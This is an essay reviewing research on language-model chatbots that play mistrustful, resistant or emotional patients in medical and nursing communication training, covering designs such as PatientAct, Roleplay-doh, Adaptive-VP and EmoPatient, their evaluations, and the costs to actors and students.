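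A chatbot could also make both mistakes in one conversation. Mrs Grant might open with an angry speech about racism in medicine and then forgive everything at the first kind word. The simulated depressed patients in PSI-Bench similarly went from early gloom to quick recovery. Chatbots playing fictional villains made subtle malice cruder. If they do the same to quiet wariness, an instruction to mistrust doctors could produce the stereotype of the angry Black patient.

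### A parent with low trust in medicine

An early study asked a chatbot to portray a mistrustful patient, though not for a racial reason. *Increasing Realism and Variety of Virtual Patient Dialogues for Prenatal Counseling Education* (Gray, 2024) used ChatGPT to write lines for an animated woman who may give birth about four months early. The simulator teaches doctors to counsel parents about what might happen to the baby. In February 2023, ChatGPT wrote 35 dialogues between a parent and a doctor. The parent was anxious in 28 and had low trust in the medical system in the other seven.

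ChatGPT also wrote the question that started each low-trust dialogue. In two of the seven questions, the parent states the mistrust outright, once with the words "I don't know if I can trust the medical field". In another, the parent mentions bad experiences. Two are about control, such as whether anything will happen to the baby without the mother's consent. The last two are about fear that something will go wrong or that the baby will be alone, and an anxious parent who trusted the doctors completely could just as easily have asked them.

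The questions about consent are arguably the best of the set, because they let a doctor notice mistrust that the parent hasn't mentioned. If a parent says she doesn't trust doctors, the student no longer has to notice it, which is the hardest part of the student's work.

A specialist in the care of newborns judged about 80% of the simulated parents' sentences reasonably realistic and 63% usable with little or no editing. These figures combine all the dialogues, so they don't show whether the mistrustful parent was more or less convincing than the anxious one. Two specialists rated the first tenth of the sentences and agreed well. One of them then rated the rest, and no real parents rated any.

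The reviewers cut the thanks from "Okay, thank you, but can you tell me more," leaving a plain request. They did so because the simulator had to reuse each line in many different conversations, not because they thought the parent was too polite.

Gray concludes that ChatGPT was a reliable source of mistrustful phrases, but seven dialogues from a 2023 model are weak evidence for that. A larger problem is that ChatGPT also wrote the doctor's side, so the study didn't test how the simulated parent would respond to a tactless trainee, or whether she would trust only the answers that deserved it. The study shows that a chatbot can write the opening of a conversation about mistrust, which is the easiest part to check by reading.

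### Practising with actors who raise racism

Simulations with human actors have gone further, because an actor can respond to what the trainee says. Kanter and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 25 students and recent graduates of a school of naturopathy, a form of alternative medicine, in the American Pacific Northwest. Thirteen attended a workshop and twelve had no training.

Everyone met two simulated patients before the workshop and two different ones afterwards, for ten minutes each. Black actors played all four. One man with diabetes said that his last doctor had called him "fat, Black, and lazy". A young woman with depression complained that a white girl would have got a call back from the mental health service. The other two patients accused no one, but the researchers expected their requests to provoke stereotypes. One was a low-income mother of five who wanted help conceiving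 again, and the other was a man asking for medicine for chronic pain. The actors had scripted instructions for these moments and improvised the rest from detailed case descriptions.

The workshop lasted five and a half hours. After an introduction and a lecture on racism in medicine, participants practised noticing their own anxiety and stereotypes while holding eye contact with someone of another race. They then spent two hours in small mixed groups, telling each other about their lives and about losses or betrayals, and responding to what they heard. The last hour was role-play with feedback.

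Assessors watched the recordings without knowing which participants had attended the workshop. The workshop group improved more in emotional rapport and in how well they responded when the patient raised race. They also reported feeling closer to the patients and having better attitudes towards minority groups.

The trial is encouraging but leaves several questions open. The final test came two days after the workshop, the comparison group had no training, and the participants had volunteered for a study of cultural competency. The patients were actors, so nobody knows whether real Black patients would have trusted these trainees more. Kanter and colleagues also did not vary how easily the actors accepted reassurance.

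A chatbot could take over some of the last hour of role-play, but the theory behind the workshop attributes much of the benefit to two people confiding in each other, and a chatbot has no life history to confide. The two-hour exchange also burdens trainees of colour by asking them to respond warmly to white colleagues as part of those colleagues' education.

A typed conversation would also miss much of what Black patients react to. Kanter and colleagues list speed of speech, warmth and body language among the signs of bias, and none of these appear in text. A typed conversation could still include other signs they list, such as anxious wording and frequent use of "we", but a chatbot would have to react to them as a patient might.

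*Racial Implicit Bias and Communication Among Physicians in a Simulated Environment* reports on a study in which 60 physicians saw Black and white standardized patients under some of the mental strain of a normal clinic. Physicians with a stronger implicit preference for white people got better communication ratings from the white actors and worse ones from the Black actors. This is a correlation, and the ratings may reflect other things about the physicians. But who plays the patient can affect the feedback, and it is not clear whose reactions a chatbot's would resemble.

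Most of the other evidence is weaker. *Implicit Bias and Patient Care* describes a simulation of racially biased care, after which participants reported feeling confident that they could recognise and manage such bias. *Addressing racism in the workplace through simulation* notes that few researchers have rigorously evaluated the many ways to teach anti-racism. Training with a chatbot would therefore add a new method to a field where even the established ones have little proof behind them.

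### What the work costs the actors

An actor in such a scene may hear the same insulting assumption from a dozen students in an afternoon, and may have heard it from real doctors before. In *Engaging and supporting standardized patients involved in equity-seeking healthcare training*, Sheth and colleagues (2025) point out that practising on actors to protect real patients can move the harm to the actors. They interviewed 15 standardized patients in Canada and the United States who had worked on simulations about equity or inclusion.

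The actors wanted to know in advance what a role involved, and some wanted a confidential way to rule out subjects when they were hired. They valued breaks, check-ins from their trainer and a chance to talk afterwards. Some had been unsure "how far is too far" when playing a part. They also worried about the instructors. One wanted instructors to have their own orientation, and another thought instructors should be able to explain to a student why a question was offensive.

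Students need to make mistakes to learn, and with a chatbot they can make clumsy remarks about race again and again without hurting anyone. This is probably the best argument for using chatbots here. Students in the King's pilot also said they could explore sensitive subjects more freely with the chatbot, and several felt less anxious than with actors or classmates. A school might reasonably let students make their first mistakes with a chatbot and bring in an actor later.

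The interviews do not show that actors want to be replaced. Many took these roles to help students and people who get worse care, and one hoped to make students more aware of people they had never met. They objected when a programme excluded someone from a role because it resembled a painful experience, and one called it "patronizing" to make that decision for them. Replacing all of them with chatbots would make that decision for every actor and take away their paid work.

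Only seven of the 15 actors interviewed identified with a marginalised group, and only one was Black, so the interviews can't show how common or severe the strain is among actors of colour who play victims of racism. They do show that the risk is real enough for experienced actors to want protection from it.

Casting human actors can also create stereotypes. *Simulation for Teaching on Racial Microaggressions and Bystander Intervention*, a British guide for teachers, advises choosing actors from varied backgrounds and discussing microaggressions with them before the students arrive. It also warns against always casting the same kind of person, such as an elderly white person, as the aggressor.

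### Who should write the patients

A medical educator, a machine learning specialist and some medical students wrote the chatbot patients at King's. Radovanović and Li do not mention advice from transgender people, people with limited English or people of North African descent. Such omissions are common. Elhilali and colleagues wanted their system to help with mistrust and cultural difference, but based its requirements on the literature and interviews with two medical students. *It Talks Like a Patient, But Feels Different* (2026) describes chatbot patients that researchers designed with medical learners. Learners know what helps them practise, but they can't easily judge whether a patient from a community they don't belong to is a caricature.

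Communities have expressed clearer views about simulations with human actors than about those with chatbots. *Addressing racism in the workplace through simulation* describes a workshop that First Nations authors helped to create. Last and colleagues interviewed standardized patients, who suggested that anyone preparing a role should be able to talk to someone who has played it or lived through the experience it portrays.

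For *Community-Engaged Qualitative Study on Supporting Transgender and Gender-Diverse Standardized Patients*, researchers drew up guidelines with the community and asked 43 people whether they agreed. All agreed that a simulation programme should build a good relationship with the local transgender community and recognise the emotional labour of playing these roles, and about 94% agreed that it should pay transgender standardized patients. The guidelines are about hiring transgender and gender-diverse actors, so applying them to people who have experienced racism and write chatbot patients goes beyond what the study covered. No study appears to have asked Black, Indigenous or other racialised patients who should write such a chatbot, or whether they want one.

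There is still a strong case for involving Black patients. If a school asked ten of them why they hesitate over a treatment, they might mention a rude receptionist, a cousin's operation or the cost of parking, and some might express no mistrust. A model working from a label is likely to lose that variety. The patients could also describe what a clinician did to gain their trust, which doctors reviewing a script can only guess.

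However, one adviser cannot represent a whole group, and describing painful experiences for a script is also emotional labour, even if a person does it once instead of every term. The people who helped to write Mrs Grant would need to read what she says to students as well as approve the script, because in the PrEP audit the model added its own biases while playing the part.

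## Ways to make a chatbot patient respond more like a real one

The simplest way to make a chatbot patient less agreeable is to tell it to be difficult. Designers can also store the patient's trust or mood separately and update it as the trainee talks, or train a new model, such as ResistClient, on examples of resistance. Schools that can't change the chatbot can adjust the teaching that accompanies it. Most studies of these methods asked whether the patient seemed realistic. None tested whether trainees who practised with the redesigned patient became more skilled than those who practised with an ordinary one.

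### Labels and difficulty levels

Many systems describe a patient as "resistant" or "distrustful", or offer easy and hard versions, as the King's pilot did. *A Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent Framework Emulating Standardized Patients* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed method. A teacher enters the patient's age, personality and communication barriers, and a language model expands them into rules about the patient's hidden aims, responsiveness and psychological defences.

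Qu and colleagues tested accuracy and role-play quality, but not trainees' skill. Their best version gave misleading replies 1.28% of the time, compared with 4.72% for a single model. It was weaker at handling leading questions in poor interviews, and they say it needs more work before it is suitable for real students.

The main objection to fixed labels, made in *PatientAct* (August 2026), is that a "resistant" patient resists kind and dismissive therapists alike. If the designer describes Mr Hale as resistant, he says "I'd rather not discuss it" both to a student who lectures him and to one who asks what bothered him about the tablets. The designer has replaced the agreeable patient in the worked example with the stubborn one. A "hard" setting has the same weakness if it makes him refuse more often whatever the student does.

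A label can still work, because the model has the conversation as context and may adjust to it. Given only a description of resistance, GPT-5.1 timed its resistance much better than chance. But a label leaves the timing to the model, and the teacher can't easily predict what the model will do.

### Turning experts' criticisms into rules

Experienced counsellors can usually spot a wrong reply, even if they don't know how to write instructions for a language model. *Roleplay-doh* describes a system that uses this ability. A counsellor chats with a draft patient and can praise, criticise or rewrite its replies. A language model turns the comment into a general rule, and the counsellor can then rewind the conversation to see whether the next attempt is better. A complaint that Mr Hale was grateful too soon might become "Don't thank the clinician until they have asked why you stopped the tablets."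 Unlike a label, this rule makes his behaviour depend on what the student does.

Twenty-five counsellors wrote 123 rules for their simulated patients, a median of five each. Fourteen of the patients had rules about being mistrustful or hesitant about help at first. Some rules contradicted each other, with twelve patients required to look for solutions actively and three required to share their feelings without looking for any. Real patients differ in the same way, so no single set of rules could make every patient realistic.

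The counsellors rated their patients with and without the rules. Five of them also judged transcripts of all 25 pairs without being told which version had the rules:

| Rating (1–7) | Creators, without rules | Creators, with rules | Judges, without rules | Judges, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | 5.24 | 6.04 | 5.32 | 5.63 |
| Challenging | 4.52 | 5.52 | 2.13 | 2.35 |
| Ready for use in training | 5.16 | 5.80 | 5.05 | 5.44 |

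All the differences were statistically significant except the judges' ratings of challenge. For challenge, the creators rated how well each patient mirrored the difficult parts of a case they remembered, whereas the judges rated how much the patient challenged the counsellor. The creators also knew which patient followed their rules. By the judges' ratings, the rules made patients more lifelike but not noticeably more challenging. But the counsellors in the transcripts were experienced, so even a realistic patient might not have challenged them much.

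A model may also break the rules. In early tests, 20% of GPT-4's replies (55 of 276) failed to follow them properly or sounded wrong in context. Sometimes the patient hesitated as if responding to encouragement the counsellor hadn't given. To fix this, the designers turned each rule into yes-or-no questions, then had the model check which ones applied and rewrite any reply that failed. They tried this on 40 replies chosen because they had gone wrong. Experts thought the checked version followed the rules better in 35% of cases and worse in 5%.

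### Mr Hale with a memory and a level of trust

PatientAct keeps most of the patient's story out of the model's standing instructions and splits it into separate memories. Each memory has a level of trust needed to reveal it, a list of topics that bring it up, and a note of whether those topics make the patient uncomfortable. Trust starts at 2.5 on a scale from 1, where the patient refuses to engage, to 4, where they are fully open. After each exchange, a language model either keeps trust the same or changes it by 0.25 or 0.5.

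The system simulates people with depression or anxiety, but the same rules would work for Mr Hale. His invented memories might look like this:

| Memory | Trust needed | Topics that bring it up | Uncomfortable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He stopped the tablets a month ago | 2.0 | Blood pressure, missed doses | No |
| He nearly went home during the wait | 2.5 | The clinic, waiting | No |
| The tablets interfere with his sex life | 3.0 | Side effects, reasons for stopping | Yes |

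On the first turn, the student asks whether the tablets have any side effects. The question brings up the third memory, but Mr Hale's trust is only 2.5, so the memory stays locked. The model writing his reply receives only a signal that the student is near a sensitive subject. The program then picks one of seven emotional reactions ("scared"), one of eight behaviours (resistance) and one of seven forms of resistance (a minimal answer). Mr Hale says, "They're fine. I just forget." The question was reasonable but nothing special, so his trust stays at 2.5.

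On the second turn, the student tells the patient that they can leave the subject of the tablets for now, and that he must be fed up after such a long wait. This unlocks the second memory, and the program picks "understood" as his reaction. "I nearly went home, to be honest," he says. Trust can rise because the student respected his wish to avoid a subject and because the student named a feeling he hadn't mentioned, so suppose it goes up by 0.5, to 3.

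On the third turn, the student asks what put him off the tablets. The third memory is now available, and Mr Hale says, "They were causing problems. With my wife, you know."

If the student had instead used the second turn to insist that the patient take his tablets every day, the patient's trust might have dropped to 2. He would then have answered the same good question on the third turn with another "I just forget." The student would have had to regain his trust first, which an agreeable patient never requires.

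### What PatientAct's tests showed

*PatientAct* tested realism. A chatbot therapist talked with PatientAct and three rival designs for 15 turns at a time, with GPT-4o playing every client. People with a background in psychology rated 80 of the conversations without knowing which design had produced them. They also rated weakened versions of PatientAct, one with every memory unlocked from the start and another with the whole story in the model's instructions:

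| Rating (1–5) | Best rival | PatientAct | All memories unlocked | Whole story in instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of disclosure | 3.65 | 4.15 | 3.22 | 3.40 |
| Quality of resistance | 3.15 | 3.82 | 2.88 | 2.78 |
| Realism | 3.52 | 4.15 | 3.32 | 3.27 |

The last two columns suggest that a model is more likely to give away a secret it can see, whatever its instructions. It is therefore better for case writers to withhold the secret from the model until the trainee has earned it.

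The tests leave out the most important comparison, between gentle and dismissive therapists. The therapist had instructions to be gentle, respect resistance and never push, so the raters never saw how the client would treat a dismissive one, even though that was the objection to fixed labels. PatientAct also has a rule that makes a client pull back after two or more productive replies in a row. Real clients may do this, but a student could take the retreat as a sign that their last question was bad.

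Patient-Ψ, whose profile never changes, came second on most of the ratings. It scored higher than both rival systems whose state changes during the conversation. So a changing mood or level of openness doesn't guarantee a more realistic patient, and a well-written profile may matter at least as much.

### A score for every reply

*Adaptive-VP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) connected the patient's behaviour to the trainee's performance more directly. The system gives nurses in South Korea practice with four kinds of difficult patient: overdependent, authoritative, aggressive and uncooperative. Three copies of a language model, acting as a nursing professor, a communication trainer and a clinical psychologist, mark each of the nurse's replies, and a point counts only if all three agree.

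The nurse gets one point for a calm and clear tone and one for empathy, and can earn up to three more for offering the patient a choice, setting a limit, and solving or reframing the problem. The nurse loses a point for giving a dismissive command, denying what the patient believes, or claiming to understand too soon. At a score of 0, the patient makes personal attacks and refuses everything. At 3, he listens briefly before resisting again, and at 5 he cooperates but stays sceptical.

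These rules make the patient slow to calm down. A warm first reply that offers no choice, limit or solution scores only 2, so he keeps complaining. The rules can also make him too forgiving later, because the nurse keeps the point for each of the three calming methods after using it once. A nurse who had used all three and then snapped at him to stop whining would still score 2, though many real patients would react as if the score had gone back to 0.

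Lee and colleagues randomly assigned 28 experienced nurses to talk with either these responsive patients or fixed versions with the same profiles. The nurses rated the responsive patients higher for realistic conversation (p = 0.008) and for staying in role (p = 0.043). One nurse who talked with the fixed patients objected that they should have calmed down when the nurse replied well.

This is stronger evidence for contingent responses than PatientAct's, because the nurses held the conversations themselves and the comparison isolated the part of the system that adapts. The marks also seem to reflect some real skill, since 15 experienced nurses scored higher overall than 15 students and newer nurses in a separate check. But Lee and colleagues left the effect on trainees' learning to future research.

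### More emotion, but not necessarily more realism

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *EmoPatient*, focused on patients who have just heard bad news about advanced cancer. A second language model, the "Emotion Director", reads the latest exchange and sets the strength of the patient's emotion and their level of composure for the next reply, each on a scale from 1 to 5. It also adds a short note on the patient's attitude to the doctor.

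The researchers built 20 patients from anonymised hospital records, and a chatbot doctor talked with each for 15 turns. Another language model scored how strongly the patients showed shock, fear, emotional breakdown and mixed feelings. With GPT-4o-mini as the patient, the average score for emotional breakdown was 2.00 out of 5 for an ordinary simulated patient, 2.72 with a fixed instruction about emotion and 3.52 with the Emotion Director. For shock, the scores were 2.45, 3.03 and 3.70.

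These scores measure intensity, although Wu and colleagues call them measures of realism. A patient who fell apart in every conversation would get full marks for breakdown, while one who went quiet and asked about the next appointment would score very low. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the patient, the Emotion Director raised the average for breakdown to 4.61. It seems unlikely that nearly every real patient reacts so strongly. Because the same chatbot played the doctor throughout, the test also can't show whether patients would have shown less distress with a tactful doctor than with a blunt one.

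Wu and colleagues acknowledge that no clinician or trainee rated the patients. That is a serious gap, because *PatientAct* found that a language model's ratings of simulated clients agreed only weakly with people's, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.37. The model's ratings even favored a weakened version of PatientAct that people had rated lower on every measure. The evaluation therefore shows that EmoPatient can display more emotion, but it doesn't convincingly show that the patients are realistic, and it provides no evidence about trainees' skill.

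### The accuser and the rationalizer

The family therapist Virginia Satir described five ways in which people communicate under stress. Bodonhelyi, Stegemann-Philipps and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Challenging Patient Interactions*, used GPT-4 to simulate patients who communicate in two of these ways. The "accuser" is a bus driver with chronic pain who is angry that nobody has cured it. The "rationalizer" is a manager with depression who has concluded that he lacks vitamin B12. At a conference on psychosomatic medicine, 14 people talked with the accuser and rated his authenticity at 3.8 out of 5, and 15 talked with the rationalizer and rated his at 3.7.

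Recognising the styles was harder. People who misread the accuser most often took him for a rationalizer or for "congruent", Satir's term for open and balanced communication, so some read the intended hostility as directness. Three of the 14 thought that none of the five styles fitted him. When participants picked adjectives for the rationalizer, 41.5% of their choices came from the list for his own style and another 41.5% from the accuser's.

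Satir's descriptions produced an accuser too harsh for a clinic, so the designers softened him, which may be why he seemed merely direct. Even so, a designer can't assume that students will face the kind of difficulty described in the instructions.

Both patients were meant to refuse psychotherapy until the clinician had acknowledged their feelings and explained how stress might be connected to their symptoms. In early versions, even expert testers had not persuaded them after ten exchanges. Bodonhelyi and colleagues then added sample replies for particular situations, such as a hesitant agreement to try therapy.

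That may have made the simulated patients too easy to persuade. Seven participants suggested psychotherapy to the rationalizer, who accepted, but only five had addressed his feelings. If he accepted every time, at least two participants persuaded him without addressing his feelings, which the designers had required.

### Teaching around the chatbot

A school can also leave the simulated patient unchanged and help students interpret its reactions. Feedback is the best-supported method, since the CARE trial found that feedback improved empathy but practice alone did not. Systems like PatientAct could make feedback more specific by showing a student where the patient's trust fell.

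A teacher could also use a debriefing to point out where the patient was unrealistically easy. After the original conversation with Mr Hale, the teacher might ask what the student had done to earn the disclosure of his secret, and what Mr Hale might have said if he had still been angry about the wait. This can be done with any chatbot and needs no new software. It doesn't seem to have been tested, and it may not fully undo the effect of a warm reply.

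Creighton University in Nebraska has students practise with a chatbot and then with a human actor. Its team first tried a chatbot as a replacement for actors in an end-of-life scenario. According to *Enhancing Difficult Conversation Skills Using an AI Chatbot*, students rated the actors higher for realism and value. The team concluded that the chatbot was not an effective replacement but could prepare students for conversations with people.

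In *Training Nursing Students in Difficult Conversations Using AI Chatbots*, Morgan, Guthrie and Iverson (2025) describe how 82 nursing students recorded a difficult conversation with Creighton's chatbot, received feedback on qualities such as empathy and clarity, and later met a standardized patient. Guthrie and Beiermann report in *Utilizing AI Chatbots as a Training Tool for Nursing Students* that 44 students answered a survey between the two stages. Some called the chatbot "helpful as a first interaction", and one said the feedback had taught them the most. Students also complained about slow replies, speech recognition errors and crashes. The chatbot was still in use in January 2026, when ClickOnDetroit reported in *Creighton nursing students use AI to practice compassionate patient conversations* that it could detect overused phrases and comment on tone.

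The sequence makes sense because the actor can correct a student who has learned to expect easy forgiveness before that student meets a real patient. But this works only if the actor is less lenient than the chatbot, and some actors are lenient too. The students also took the survey before meeting the actor, so it could not show whether the chatbot had prepared them well. The study had no comparison group that practised only with actors, so it did not establish any effect on skill.

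### What harder patients cost

A more difficult patient can upset the student. Lee and colleagues cite research suggesting that very hostile simulations cause distress and reduce confidence, so their system checks each reply for abuse and rewrites it if necessary. They also cite a news report that 57.4% of new nurses in South Korea resign within a year, and research that lists conflict with patients and families as one reason. These nurses probably need practice with difficult patients more than most, but a bad experience in training could give them another reason to leave.

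The risk may be greater with a chatbot because students often use it alone. A teacher watching an actor can stop the scene when a student starts to cry. A student who has just told one of Wu's patients that the cancer has spread may have nobody to talk to afterwards. Schools could let students pause or lower the difficulty, and could keep the most distressing cases for supervised sessions.

Discouragement is a separate problem, because a patient can be polite and still make a beginner feel that nothing works. One of the nurses who tried the fixed patients worried that a patient who never calms down might discourage beginners. A responsive patient should be less discouraging, since good work has some effect, but it could still be too hard for a student who can't yet do anything well.

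Simulated resistance can also be as artificial as the agreement it replaces. When Bodonhelyi's team gave the accuser chatbot sample answers, it repeated them, and when they asked for body language, it described hitting the table and slamming the door. Adding a demographic description to a label like "distrustful" may also produce a stereotype. A student who practises with such a patient might learn to wait until it runs out of scripted objections, or to treat every objection as bad temper.

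*Roleplay-doh* warns that counsellors who do well with a simulated patient may overestimate how well they would help a real one. More realism could make this overconfidence worse, because students have more reason to trust their performance when the patient seems convincing.

The more elaborate designs are also slower and have more parts that can fail. For each reply, PatientAct needs separate steps to choose a reaction and a behaviour, write the reply and update the patient's trust, while Adaptive-VP needs three markers, a writer and a safety check. Delays had already spoiled the realism for some students at Creighton. Before adopting one of these designs, a school could ask a few clinicians to talk to the simulated patient twice, once well and once badly. If they can't tell the two sets of replies apart, the added steps aren't helping.
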